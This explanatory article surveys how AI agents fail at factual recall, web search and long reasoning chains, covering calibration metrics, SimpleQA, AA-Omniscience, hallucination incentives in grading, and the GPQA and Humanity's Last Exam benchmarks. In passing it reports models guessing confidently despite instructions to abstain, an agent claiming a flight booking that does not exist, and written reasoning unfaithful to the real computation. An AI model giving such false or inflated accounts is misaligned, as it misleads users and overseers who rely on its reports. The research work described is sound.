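# How AI agents fail at factual questions and at long chains of reasoning

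## Three kinds of task and what reliability means

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to produce text one short piece at a time. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search, reads the result, and chooses again until it gives an answer. People use agents to look up facts, to write summaries from documents and to work through long calculations, and agents make mistakes in all three. An agent that misremembers a date, one that misreads a web page and one that makes an error partway through a calculation can return the same wrong number. The causes have little in common, and a check that catches one will often miss the others.

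As an invented example, suppose that Edith Varnholt, a minor English composer, was born on 14 March 1871, and a user asks an agent for her date of birth.

In factual recall, the agent has no documents or tools, so its answer has to come from what the model learned in training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses birthdays as its main example of facts that are hard to learn, because knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help a model work out a new one. If Varnholt's birthday appeared in the training text only once, in an obituary, the model may have retained nothing usable and still give a full date that looks just as plausible as the right one.

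With a search engine, the agent finds an obituary that dates the birth to 1872 and a biographical dictionary that cites the parish register and dates it to 1871. In this search-then-synthesise task, the agent must find the evidence, notice that the two pages disagree, judge which deserves more trust and write an answer that matches that judgement. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates "deep search", where the hard part is locating a specific fact, from "deep research", where the hard part is reconciling many sources and organising them into a consistent report. The Varnholt question needs a little of both. An agent with a good memory for dates can still fail if it never opens the dictionary.

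Finally, suppose that Varnholt's godfather put £100 in a savings account on the day she was born, and that the bank set a new interest rate every calendar year. The user supplies the table of rates and asks for the balance on her thirtieth birthday. The agent has to do thirty multiplications, each starting from the result of the previous one. A reasoning chain is a sequence of steps in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If the agent applies 5.4% instead of 4.5% in the seventh year, the balance comes out about 0.9% too high and stays that way for the remaining twenty-three years, even if every later multiplication is correct. If the agent has the wrong birth year, it starts on the wrong row of the table and gets a wrong balance even if it does all thirty multiplications correctly.

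Some researchers use a stricter definition of reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a search through intermediate states, in which both the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. A proof or a plan would meet this definition, but the savings problem would not, because anyone can write down its thirty steps before starting. The difference matters when interpreting experiments, because a model that can carry out a list of steps may still be poor at working out what the steps should be.

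Real tasks mix the three. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places tasks on a continuum according to how much the model has to transform information after retrieving it, and uses labels such as "knowledge-centric" to mark only the dominant demand. One question in a Google test of search asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, which takes several lookups and two additions. Reasoning can also help with recall. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that models did better on factual questions when they reasoned before answering, mainly because reasoning made stored facts easier to recall. Breaking hard questions into parts explained little of the gain. The data included SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short questions of which 903 ask for a single fact with no intermediate lookup. Recall can also take the place of reasoning. As Nwadike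 and colleagues point out, a model trained on thousands of near-identical problems may complete a familiar pattern where the test's designers intended it to reason.

The three abilities are still separate enough that one model can beat another on one of them and lose on a different one. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), the source of the boxer question, tested fifteen models on recall without tools, on search, and on writing from a supplied document. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on recall, against 30.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On writing from a document the order reversed, with 36.2% for o3 and 69.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced both. Each set of questions was filtered for difficulty in its own way, so subtracting a model's recall score from its search score would be a mistake. The reversal doesn't depend on the filtering, because both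 models answered the same questions in each test.

### The agent loop and the trajectory

Most agents in the research literature follow a similar loop. The model plans by writing a short note on what it needs next, such as Varnholt's birth date. It then acts by calling a tool, and reads the result. Finally, it decides whether it has enough information to answer or needs to repeat the loop.

Yu and colleagues reduce the tools to three. A search call returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets; a fetch call returns the text of one page; a stop call ends the loop. At step *t* the agent chooses its action based only on its history, which consists of the original question and all actions and results so far. If the agent notes "born 1872" at step three, that note is part of the input to every later step, with the same status as a line from the parish register.

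An ordinary program runs this loop by passing on the model's tool calls, adding the results to the model's input and enforcing any limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls this program the harness and notes that any test of an agent tests the harness and the model together. Some failures therefore have nothing to do with knowledge or reasoning. For example, a website may block automated visitors, or the model may write a tool call that the harness cannot parse.

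A trajectory is the full record of a run: the agent's steps, its tool calls, the results and the final answer. *AURA-Eval* (2026) writes it as a list of triples, (*t*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁), (*t*₂, *a*₂, *o*₂) and so on, where *t* is the agent's written thought, *a* the action and *o* the resulting observation. In the Varnholt case, one triple might hold the thought "the obituary gives 1872, check the dictionary", a fetch call, and the text of the dictionary entry. An investigator can use the trajectory to check whether the right year ever appeared in what the agent read.

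An agent's final report can differ from the state of the world. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. The agent's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to the computation that produced the answer, so Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to assess both whether the steps in a written chain are valid and whether the chain is faithful to the process behind the answer.

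Trajectories are long, and a test may produce thousands of them, so researchers usually use a judge model, a language model that grades answers or labels errors, to read them. Error rates measured this way are affected by the judge's own errors. For its recall questions, FACTS had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade each answer three times against a reference answer and averaged the grades. This is fairly easy for a judge, but finding false statements in longer answers is harder. On FACTS's image questions, human annotators confirmed only 63% of the contradictions that the judge flagged, and the judge found 78% of those that the annotators had marked. Anthropic adds that judge models can grade the same answer differently on different occasions, and recommends checking them regularly against human experts.

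### What one accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy is the share of tasks an agent gets right, and it is the number most benchmarks report. If an agent scores 80% on a set of questions like the Varnholt ones, we can't tell from that score what went wrong in the other 20%.

The score doesn't show why an answer is wrong. A wrong balance may come from a misremembered year, an unopened page or a multiplication mistake, and each needs a different fix. A correct balance doesn't prove that the work behind it was sound either, because two mistakes can cancel out or the agent can guess correctly. Yu and colleagues likewise observe that a correct response need not come from a valid process.

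Accuracy also doesn't show whether an error will recur. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate. For example, two agents might each attempt ten tasks five times. One fails the same two tasks in every run and passes the rest, while the other fails each task exactly once, so both score 80%. Running each task several times and keeping the most common answer would raise the second agent to 100% but wouldn't help the first. The first would reach 100% if it were not given the two tasks it always fails, but withholding those tasks from the second wouldn't improve its score. Researchers call the property that distinguishes these agents outcome consistency.

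Whether anyone could notice an error depends on how the agent presents what it does not know. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, though Kalai and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for confident and plausible falsehoods. An unsupported claim is a statement that the documents the agent retrieved do not back up, and it can be true. If the agent has read only the obituary, which gives 1872, and writes 1871 from memory, the year is correct, but a reader who checks the citations will find no support for it. If the agent writes 1872 and cites the obituary, the source supports the claim, so the same check will miss the error.

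Instead of making a doubtful claim, an agent can abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the answer is unknown. Plain accuracy scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, which can hide a large difference in behaviour. On the FACTS recall questions, o3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5, 57.0% to 55.7%. But o3 abstained on 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 on 13.3%, so about 41% of o3's responses were wrong, compared with 31% of GPT-5's. A user who acts on whatever the agent tells them would probably be better off with GPT-5.

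These examples point to a broader property, reliability. Borrowing from aviation and nuclear engineering, Rabanser and colleagues split it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in wording or tools, predictability of failure, and safety, which means limited harm when something fails. Across fifteen models released over about two years, they found that overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose a good deal. They tested the models on only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, so the gap may well be larger or smaller with other benchmarks or harnesses.

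### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can warn of an error by attaching a confidence level to its answer. Researchers most often get this by asking the agent for it. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, had agents rate their confidence after finishing each task. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) explains that the meaning of the rating depends on when it is given. Before the model has reasoned, its confidence can only estimate how often it would solve a question like this, while afterwards it can estimate whether the particular answer it gave is right.

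Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Kalai and colleagues use the old example of a weather forecaster, whose forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
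| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 30% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 10 points |

The agent is overconfident in the top row and slightly underconfident in the bottom one. To put a single number on this, researchers sort answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence and average the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. The result is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

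Here *n*_b is the number of answers in bin *b* and *N* the total. For the ten answers it comes to 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20. The root-mean-square calibration error squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √( Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

That gives √(0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 0.22. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so with the same bins the root-mean-square figure is always at least as large as the expected calibration error, as *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) explains. The root-mean-square version is less common, though *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes it as having a sounder theoretical basis. Scale AI uses it to report results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Rabanser and colleagues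 subtract the expected calibration error from 1, so that higher is better. Comparing published calibration figures therefore requires checking which formula each one uses.

The expected calibration error also depends on the bins. If all ten answers go into one wide bin, the average confidence is 60% and the accuracy 50%, so the error drops to 0.10 although no answer has changed. The overconfidence in one row has partly cancelled the underconfidence in the other. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) mentions this dependence on the number of bins and also notes that when accuracy is high, a model can score well by being uniformly confident. A model that gets 95 answers in 100 right and gives 97% confidence for every one has an error of only 0.02, but its user can't tell from the confidence scores which five answers are wrong.

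The user needs discrimination for that. The standard measure, AUROC, is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The ten answers give 25 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 9 and ties in 12, so the score is (9 + 6)/25, or 0.60.

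Another agent gets the same five questions right but attaches 50% confidence to all ten answers. Its calibration error is zero by either formula, and its AUROC is 0.5. Finlay and colleagues warn about this case, in which a model looks well calibrated because it reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every question. By contrast, an agent that claims 100% for its five right answers and 90% for its five wrong ones is badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.45, but anyone who learns to distrust its 90% answers will catch every mistake.

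Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination had not improved on GAIA and had become worse in some of the newest models. GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that combine web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning.

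## Recalling facts from memory and the problem of guessing

Factual recall is the easiest of the three tasks to set up as a test. The model answers a question from memory, and a grader compares its answer with a reference answer. It is harder to decide how many points a model should get for saying it doesn't know.

### How SimpleQA was built

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, contains 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that human annotators wrote each question to have one answer that would not change over time, and linked a web page that supported the answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would not qualify, because both Chicago and the name of a law firm would be correct, but asking which city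 they met in would fix this.

The annotators collected SimpleQA's questions adversarially, reading four answers from OpenAI models to each new question and dropping it unless at least one was wrong. All four answers came from versions of GPT-4 until near the end, when the team swapped one version for the weaker GPT-3.5 to let in slightly easier questions. A SimpleQA score is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model errs on everyday questions, where it may do far better. Anthropic's Claude models also scored low despite playing no part in the selection, so the questions are not just hard for GPT-4.

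A second annotator then answered every question without seeing the first answer. The team kept a question only if the two answers agreed and the sources came from at least two websites. Finally, a third annotator answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Fifteen of the 56 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the annotator's. The other 28 were due to real faults in the questions, such as one about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, on which reputable websites disagree. Wei and colleagues conclude that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, so differences of a point or two near the top of the scale would mean little.

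A judge model gives each answer one of three grades. An answer is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even with a hedge. For example, a model gets no credit if it names the right footballer but adds that a second one may have scored too. Anything else, such as "I don't know", counts as not attempted. The team read 300 graded answers by hand and disagreed with two of the grades.

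With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* not attempted, accuracy is *c*/(*c* + *i* + *n*) and accuracy when attempted is *c*/(*c* + *i*). SimpleQA's headline number, the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

F = 2*c* / (2*c* + 2*i* + *n*)

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model can't get a high F-score by answering only the ten questions it is most sure of. But the F-score penalizes wrong answers fairly lightly. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly and abstained on the rest. GPT-4o still had the higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0.

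### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

The original set was repetitive. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found that it had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities and that almost a third of all its answers were dates. They cut the set to 1,000 in stages. Keeping one question per source page left 3,095, and removing near-duplicates left 2,664. They next dropped questions, regardless of their quality, whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content, which left 1,855. Balancing the topics and answer types left 1,218. They then looked for conflicting sources, correcting some answers and deleting 145 questions. Finally, they removed 73 that leading models all got right.

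They also changed the grading. The old instructions required a number to be right to the last significant figure of the reference answer. The new reference answers give an acceptable range, so an answer of 8,333 is now marked correct when the actual number of United Nations volunteers was 8,282. If a model lists several candidate answers without settling on one, the judge marks the question as not attempted.

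Average scores hardly changed, because removing faulty questions made the test easier and choosing hard ones made it harder. But GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did significantly worse than on the original. The selection may partly explain this, since Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, an earlier Claude model and a Gemini model to decide which questions were hard.

Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score on SimpleQA Verified in September 2025, at 55.6, followed by GPT-5 at 52.3. With tools such as search, models answered nearly every question correctly. A SimpleQA score therefore needs a label saying whether the model could search, because a score in the high nineties with search mainly shows that the answers are easy to find online. These models are now out of date. For late 2026, the clearest figures on recall without tools come from another benchmark, AA-Omniscience,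 where the best model answers 68% of the questions correctly. The two benchmarks use different questions, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure progress.

When a model answers wrongly on any of these tests, it may never have seen the fact in training, or it may have seen the fact and failed to recall it. Cheng and colleagues tried to make the first explanation less likely in the recall part of FACTS by requiring Wikipedia to support every answer, since models have very probably trained on Wikipedia. Wikipedia is also a source for about 3,500 SimpleQA questions, which is most of them, although SimpleQA wasn't designed to require this.

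### Two models on 1,000 questions

AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently. Its two main measures, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) define them in *AA-Omniscience*, treat wrong answers more harshly than the F-score does. With *p* for partially correct answers and *a* for abstentions, they are

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

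hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Suppose two models get the same 1,000 questions, and every answer is either right or wrong. Model A answers all of them and gets half right. Model B can recall slightly fewer facts and abstains on 450 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 500 | 450 |
| Wrong | 500 | 100 |
| Abstained | 0 | 450 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Accuracy when attempted | 50% | 82% |
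| F-score | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| AA-Omniscience index | 0 | 35 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 18% |

Model A has higher accuracy, but Model B scores better on every other measure. B's accuracy when attempted is 450/550, or about 82%, its F-score is 900/1,550, or about 58%, and its index is 100 × (450 − 100)/1,000 = 35.

The denominator of the hallucination rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly. A answered 500 questions correctly and 500 incorrectly, so its rate is 100% even though half of its answers are right. B gave 100 wrong answers and abstained on 450 questions, so its rate is 100 out of 550, or 18%. The share of B's answers that are wrong is also 18%, but only because B happened to abstain as often as it was right. The two percentages generally differ, often by a lot.

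The F-score also rewards some guessing. Wei and colleagues prove that a model always gains by guessing when it is more than 50% sure, but guessing can raise the score at lower confidence too. Each additional answer adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice the chance of being right to the numerator, so guessing helps whenever that chance is above half the current F-score. For B, that threshold is 29%. If B guessed on all 450 remaining questions and got 30% of them right, its wrong answers would rise from 100 to 415. Its F-score would still rise slightly, from 0.581 to 0.585, while its index would fall from 35 to 17.

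OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two real models of this kind on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini is two points ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

### Why models guess

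*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains guessing in two parts, one for each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the text it is given. In post-training, developers adjust its behaviour, often to reduce false statements.

For pretraining, they compare writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test made up half of true statements from the training text and half of plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take it by labelling a statement true if the model would write it with probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and false otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

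error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

The test can go wrong in two ways, and each implies false output. If the model accepts a tenth of all the falsehoods, each of these has a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a tenth of what the model writes. If the model rejects true statements that make up a tenth of the training text, and δ is small, then about a tenth of its own output also lies below the cut-off. Each true statement in that tenth has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so true statements can fill at most |V|/|E| of the output. Falsehoods must fill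 the rest of the tenth. Adding the two cases gives the inequality, with a factor of 2 because each kind of statement makes up half of the test.

The inequality is strongest where no pattern separates true statements from false ones. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, and each correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives, which also makes |V|/|E| tiny.

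To estimate how many such facts there are, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If many items in a sample appear exactly once, there are probably many more that the sample missed, and the share of one-time items is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. They define the singleton rate, *sr*, as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. For facts without a pattern, with at least 99% probability,

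error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any one question has. With a hundred million examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the second and third terms come to about two percentage points. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a well-calibrated model will therefore get at least 18% or so of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if every date in the training text is correct.

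Some false answers have other causes. Models also repeat errors from their training text, and some fail at tasks that have a clear pattern. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, while a reasoning model from the same company spelled the word out and counted one.

In principle, post-training could teach a model to abstain on the birthdays it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Right-or-wrong grading gives an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, and even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model maximizes its expected score by never abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but its scale may still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains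 a false statement.

### When a guess pays

The remedy they propose is to charge for wrong answers and to state the price in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence level that the instructions announce. A model that is right with probability *p* expects to gain

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is better than abstaining when the expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence exceeds the announced level.

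At a threshold of *t* = 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, the same as in the AA-Omniscience index. At 0.9 it is 9 points. At 0.75 it is 3, although the paper gives 2, which is the correct penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. Right-or-wrong grading is the case *t* = 0, where a guess is worth making if it has any chance of being right.

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer can change which model looks useful. With no penalty, A scores 500 points and B scores 450. With a penalty of 1 point, A scores 0 and B scores 350, and with a penalty of 3 points, A scores −1,000 and B scores 150. At 9 points B's score is also negative, at −450, because only 82% of its answers are right. B would then do better to abstain on every question unless it can pick out the answers that are more than 90% likely to be right, which requires good discrimination.

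Wei and colleagues had already suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty, and that existing mainstream tests should adopt it. One model can be best at every penalty if the penalty is stated, but if it is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model comes first can depend on the size the tester chose. A tester can also ask the same questions with several stated penalties and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises, and whether the answers it still gives are right often enough. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to put a number on its confidence.

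### Objections and replies

Kalai and colleagues argue that their pretraining theorem doesn't make hallucination unavoidable, because the bound applies to calibrated models fresh from pretraining. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound allows this because the program imitates the training text very badly, which makes δ large.

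A more technical worry is what the theory counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the framework, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, treats any statement that the source of the training text could produce as a fact. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something true that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version instead divides statements into valid and false ones and assumes that all the training text is valid. Real training text contains errors, but repeating them would only raise the model's error rate, so the theory's lower bound on that rate is cautious.

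The second half of the argument, about grading, has weaker support. It shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but it isn't based on an experiment in which developers changed the grading and retrained a model. Developers have also made very different choices under the same benchmarks. On SimpleQA Verified, o3 attempted 99.3% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%. The incentive is real, but it clearly doesn't determine how a model behaves. Google's models show that a score can rise a lot with little new knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 on the AA-Omniscience index in November 2025, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is listed at 33 on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. Accuracy stayed at around 55%, so nearly all of the gain came from giving fewer wrong answers.

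Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding hallucination tests alongside the old ones would be enough, because a model that abstains when unsure would still lose on the many tests that dominate the rankings. According to Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's general ranking of models now gives 10% of the total to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination on it. A developer therefore loses some points when a model guesses wrong, though accuracy still carries twice the weight. Giving models search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because under right-or-wrong grading, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

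Finally, the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude. A date off by a day counts as wrong, just like one off by a century, and the categories suit single facts better than biographies. Kalai and colleagues concede this and argue that three categories are at least better than two. The problem with longer answers is serious for all short-question tests. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) put the same factual questions to 16 models, once alone and once as part of a more complex request. The two answers often differed. Accuracy also depended on a question's position in the request, and right and wrong answers tended to come in runs. A good SimpleQA score is therefore weak evidence that the dates in a model's long essay are right.

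### AA-Omniscience and the rates of autumn 2026

The original AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. An agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. Models take the test without tools. They are told that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, so a model that guesses anyway is going against its instructions.

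In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39% against Claude's 36%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Jackson and colleagues point out that, under their formula, a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Even the model that refused most often attempted 42% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead days later. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it led mainly because of its 53% accuracy, despite a hallucination rate of 88%.

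In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed AA-Omniscience questions that had become too easy, so scores on the new version are not comparable with the old ones. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. The firm's October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gives a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort.

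Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest. This does not mean that 59% of all its answers are false, because the total number of wrong answers also depends on accuracy. The index equals accuracy minus the hallucination rate times the share of questions not answered correctly, so the shares of right and wrong answers can be estimated for two of the models from the published numbers. Opus 5.5 has an index of 48, which implies that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong, so roughly one in five of the answers it gave was false. Gemini 4 Carbon, with an index of 54, got about 59% right and under 5% wrong, or about one false answer in fourteen.

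A model with a low hallucination rate may also know little. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% but was not among the top three on the index, where the third-place score was 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for the older version, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, has the lowest rate of all, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, 68%, but an index of only 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly. That is a hallucination rate of nearly 70%, and roughly one in four of the answers it gave was false. Someone choosing a model for medical or legal questions would want to see both the accuracy and the hallucination rate.

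Companies also publish their own "hallucination rates". When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it first announced a rate of 4.2% and hours later changed it to 2%, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found from archived copies of the page. Neither number can be meaningfully compared with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra unless we know which questions OpenAI used and what denominator it used to calculate the rate.

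### What a recall failure looks like

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It replied 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Each reply was in the requested format, with nothing to mark it as a guess. The replies look suspicious only when compared, which is why some monitoring methods ask the same question repeatedly.

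A user normally sees one reply. If an agent without tools wrongly gives Varnholt's birth date as 14 March 1872, the trajectory contains only the question and a fluent answer, with no intermediate work to inspect. If the agent had taken the year from the obituary, an investigator could open the page and compare it with other sources. In the savings problem, an investigator could redo the thirty multiplications. A reasoning model may write a few sentences before it answers, but a line such as "I recall that she was born in 1872" only repeats the answer. Someone has to look up the year to find out that it is wrong.

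## Two expert exams that mix knowledge with reasoning

AI companies often report scores on exams that specialists wrote, where a model has to know something obscure and then reason from it. The two best-known are GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. People commonly cite these scores as evidence of reasoning ability, but a wrong answer may come from a gap in knowledge, bad reasoning or a fault in the exam.

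### GPQA and its four options

For GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) hired people with or working towards a PhD to write multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Another expert in the same field tried each question and suggested changes. The writer revised it, and a further expert tried the new version. Three skilled people from other fields then attempted it with unrestricted use of the web. They earned $10 per question plus $30 for a right answer, and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question. The experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%.

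The essay *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues from this gap that the exam measures a kind of information retrieval that search engines can't match. The gap shows that specialist knowledge matters a lot, but it doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant. The experts presumably had most of the relevant knowledge and still missed about a third of the questions. Rein and colleagues then showed them the question writer's explanations and sorted 191 of their wrong answers by cause. Discounting the cases where an expert clearly recognised their own mistake raises expert accuracy from 65% to 74%, so these mistakes account for about nine of the 35 missing points. The rest came from a mixture of gaps in the experts' knowledge and faults in the questions.

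Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. If someone knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, the expected score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

which gives *k* = (4*s* − 1)/3. By this formula the non-experts knew only about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. Real guesses are rarely blind, however. Someone who can rule out two options has an even chance of being right without being able to solve the problem.

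Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The experts agreed on the answers to these questions, in some cases after one of them admitted a mistake, and most non-experts got them wrong. The often-quoted accuracies of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts are for the full collection of 546 questions. On Diamond the experts averaged 81.3%, according to the benchmark tracker LabIndex. Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions partly because these experts had answered them correctly, so a new group of experts might well score lower.

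Models are now well past that figure. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% in autumn 2026, or about seven wrong answers. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. If that is right, Astra must have picked the official answer on at least nine of the invalid questions. It might have memorised the published answers or chosen the option that the writer most likely had in mind, but the estimate could also be too high. Seven errors on a set with this many doubtful questions are weak evidence of what the model can't do. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its general index because the benchmark was saturated.

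A model can also lose points because it refuses a question, even if it has the knowledge and reasoning to answer it. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block some biology and chemistry questions, and Anthropic offers a fallback that passes blocked questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback on. Counting refusals as failures cut the score to about 56%.

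### How Humanity's Last Exam was built

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI wanted an exam that would stay hard for longer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) describe the exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in Nature in January 2026, about a year after the exam's first release.

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. The public exam has 2,500 questions, of which 41% are in mathematics and the rest range from chemistry to classics. About 14% include an image. Some questions depend heavily on knowledge, such as one on how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Others provide nearly all the information the solver needs. One computer science question defines a random process on a graph, and the solver must determine on which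 graphs the process settles into a uniform distribution.

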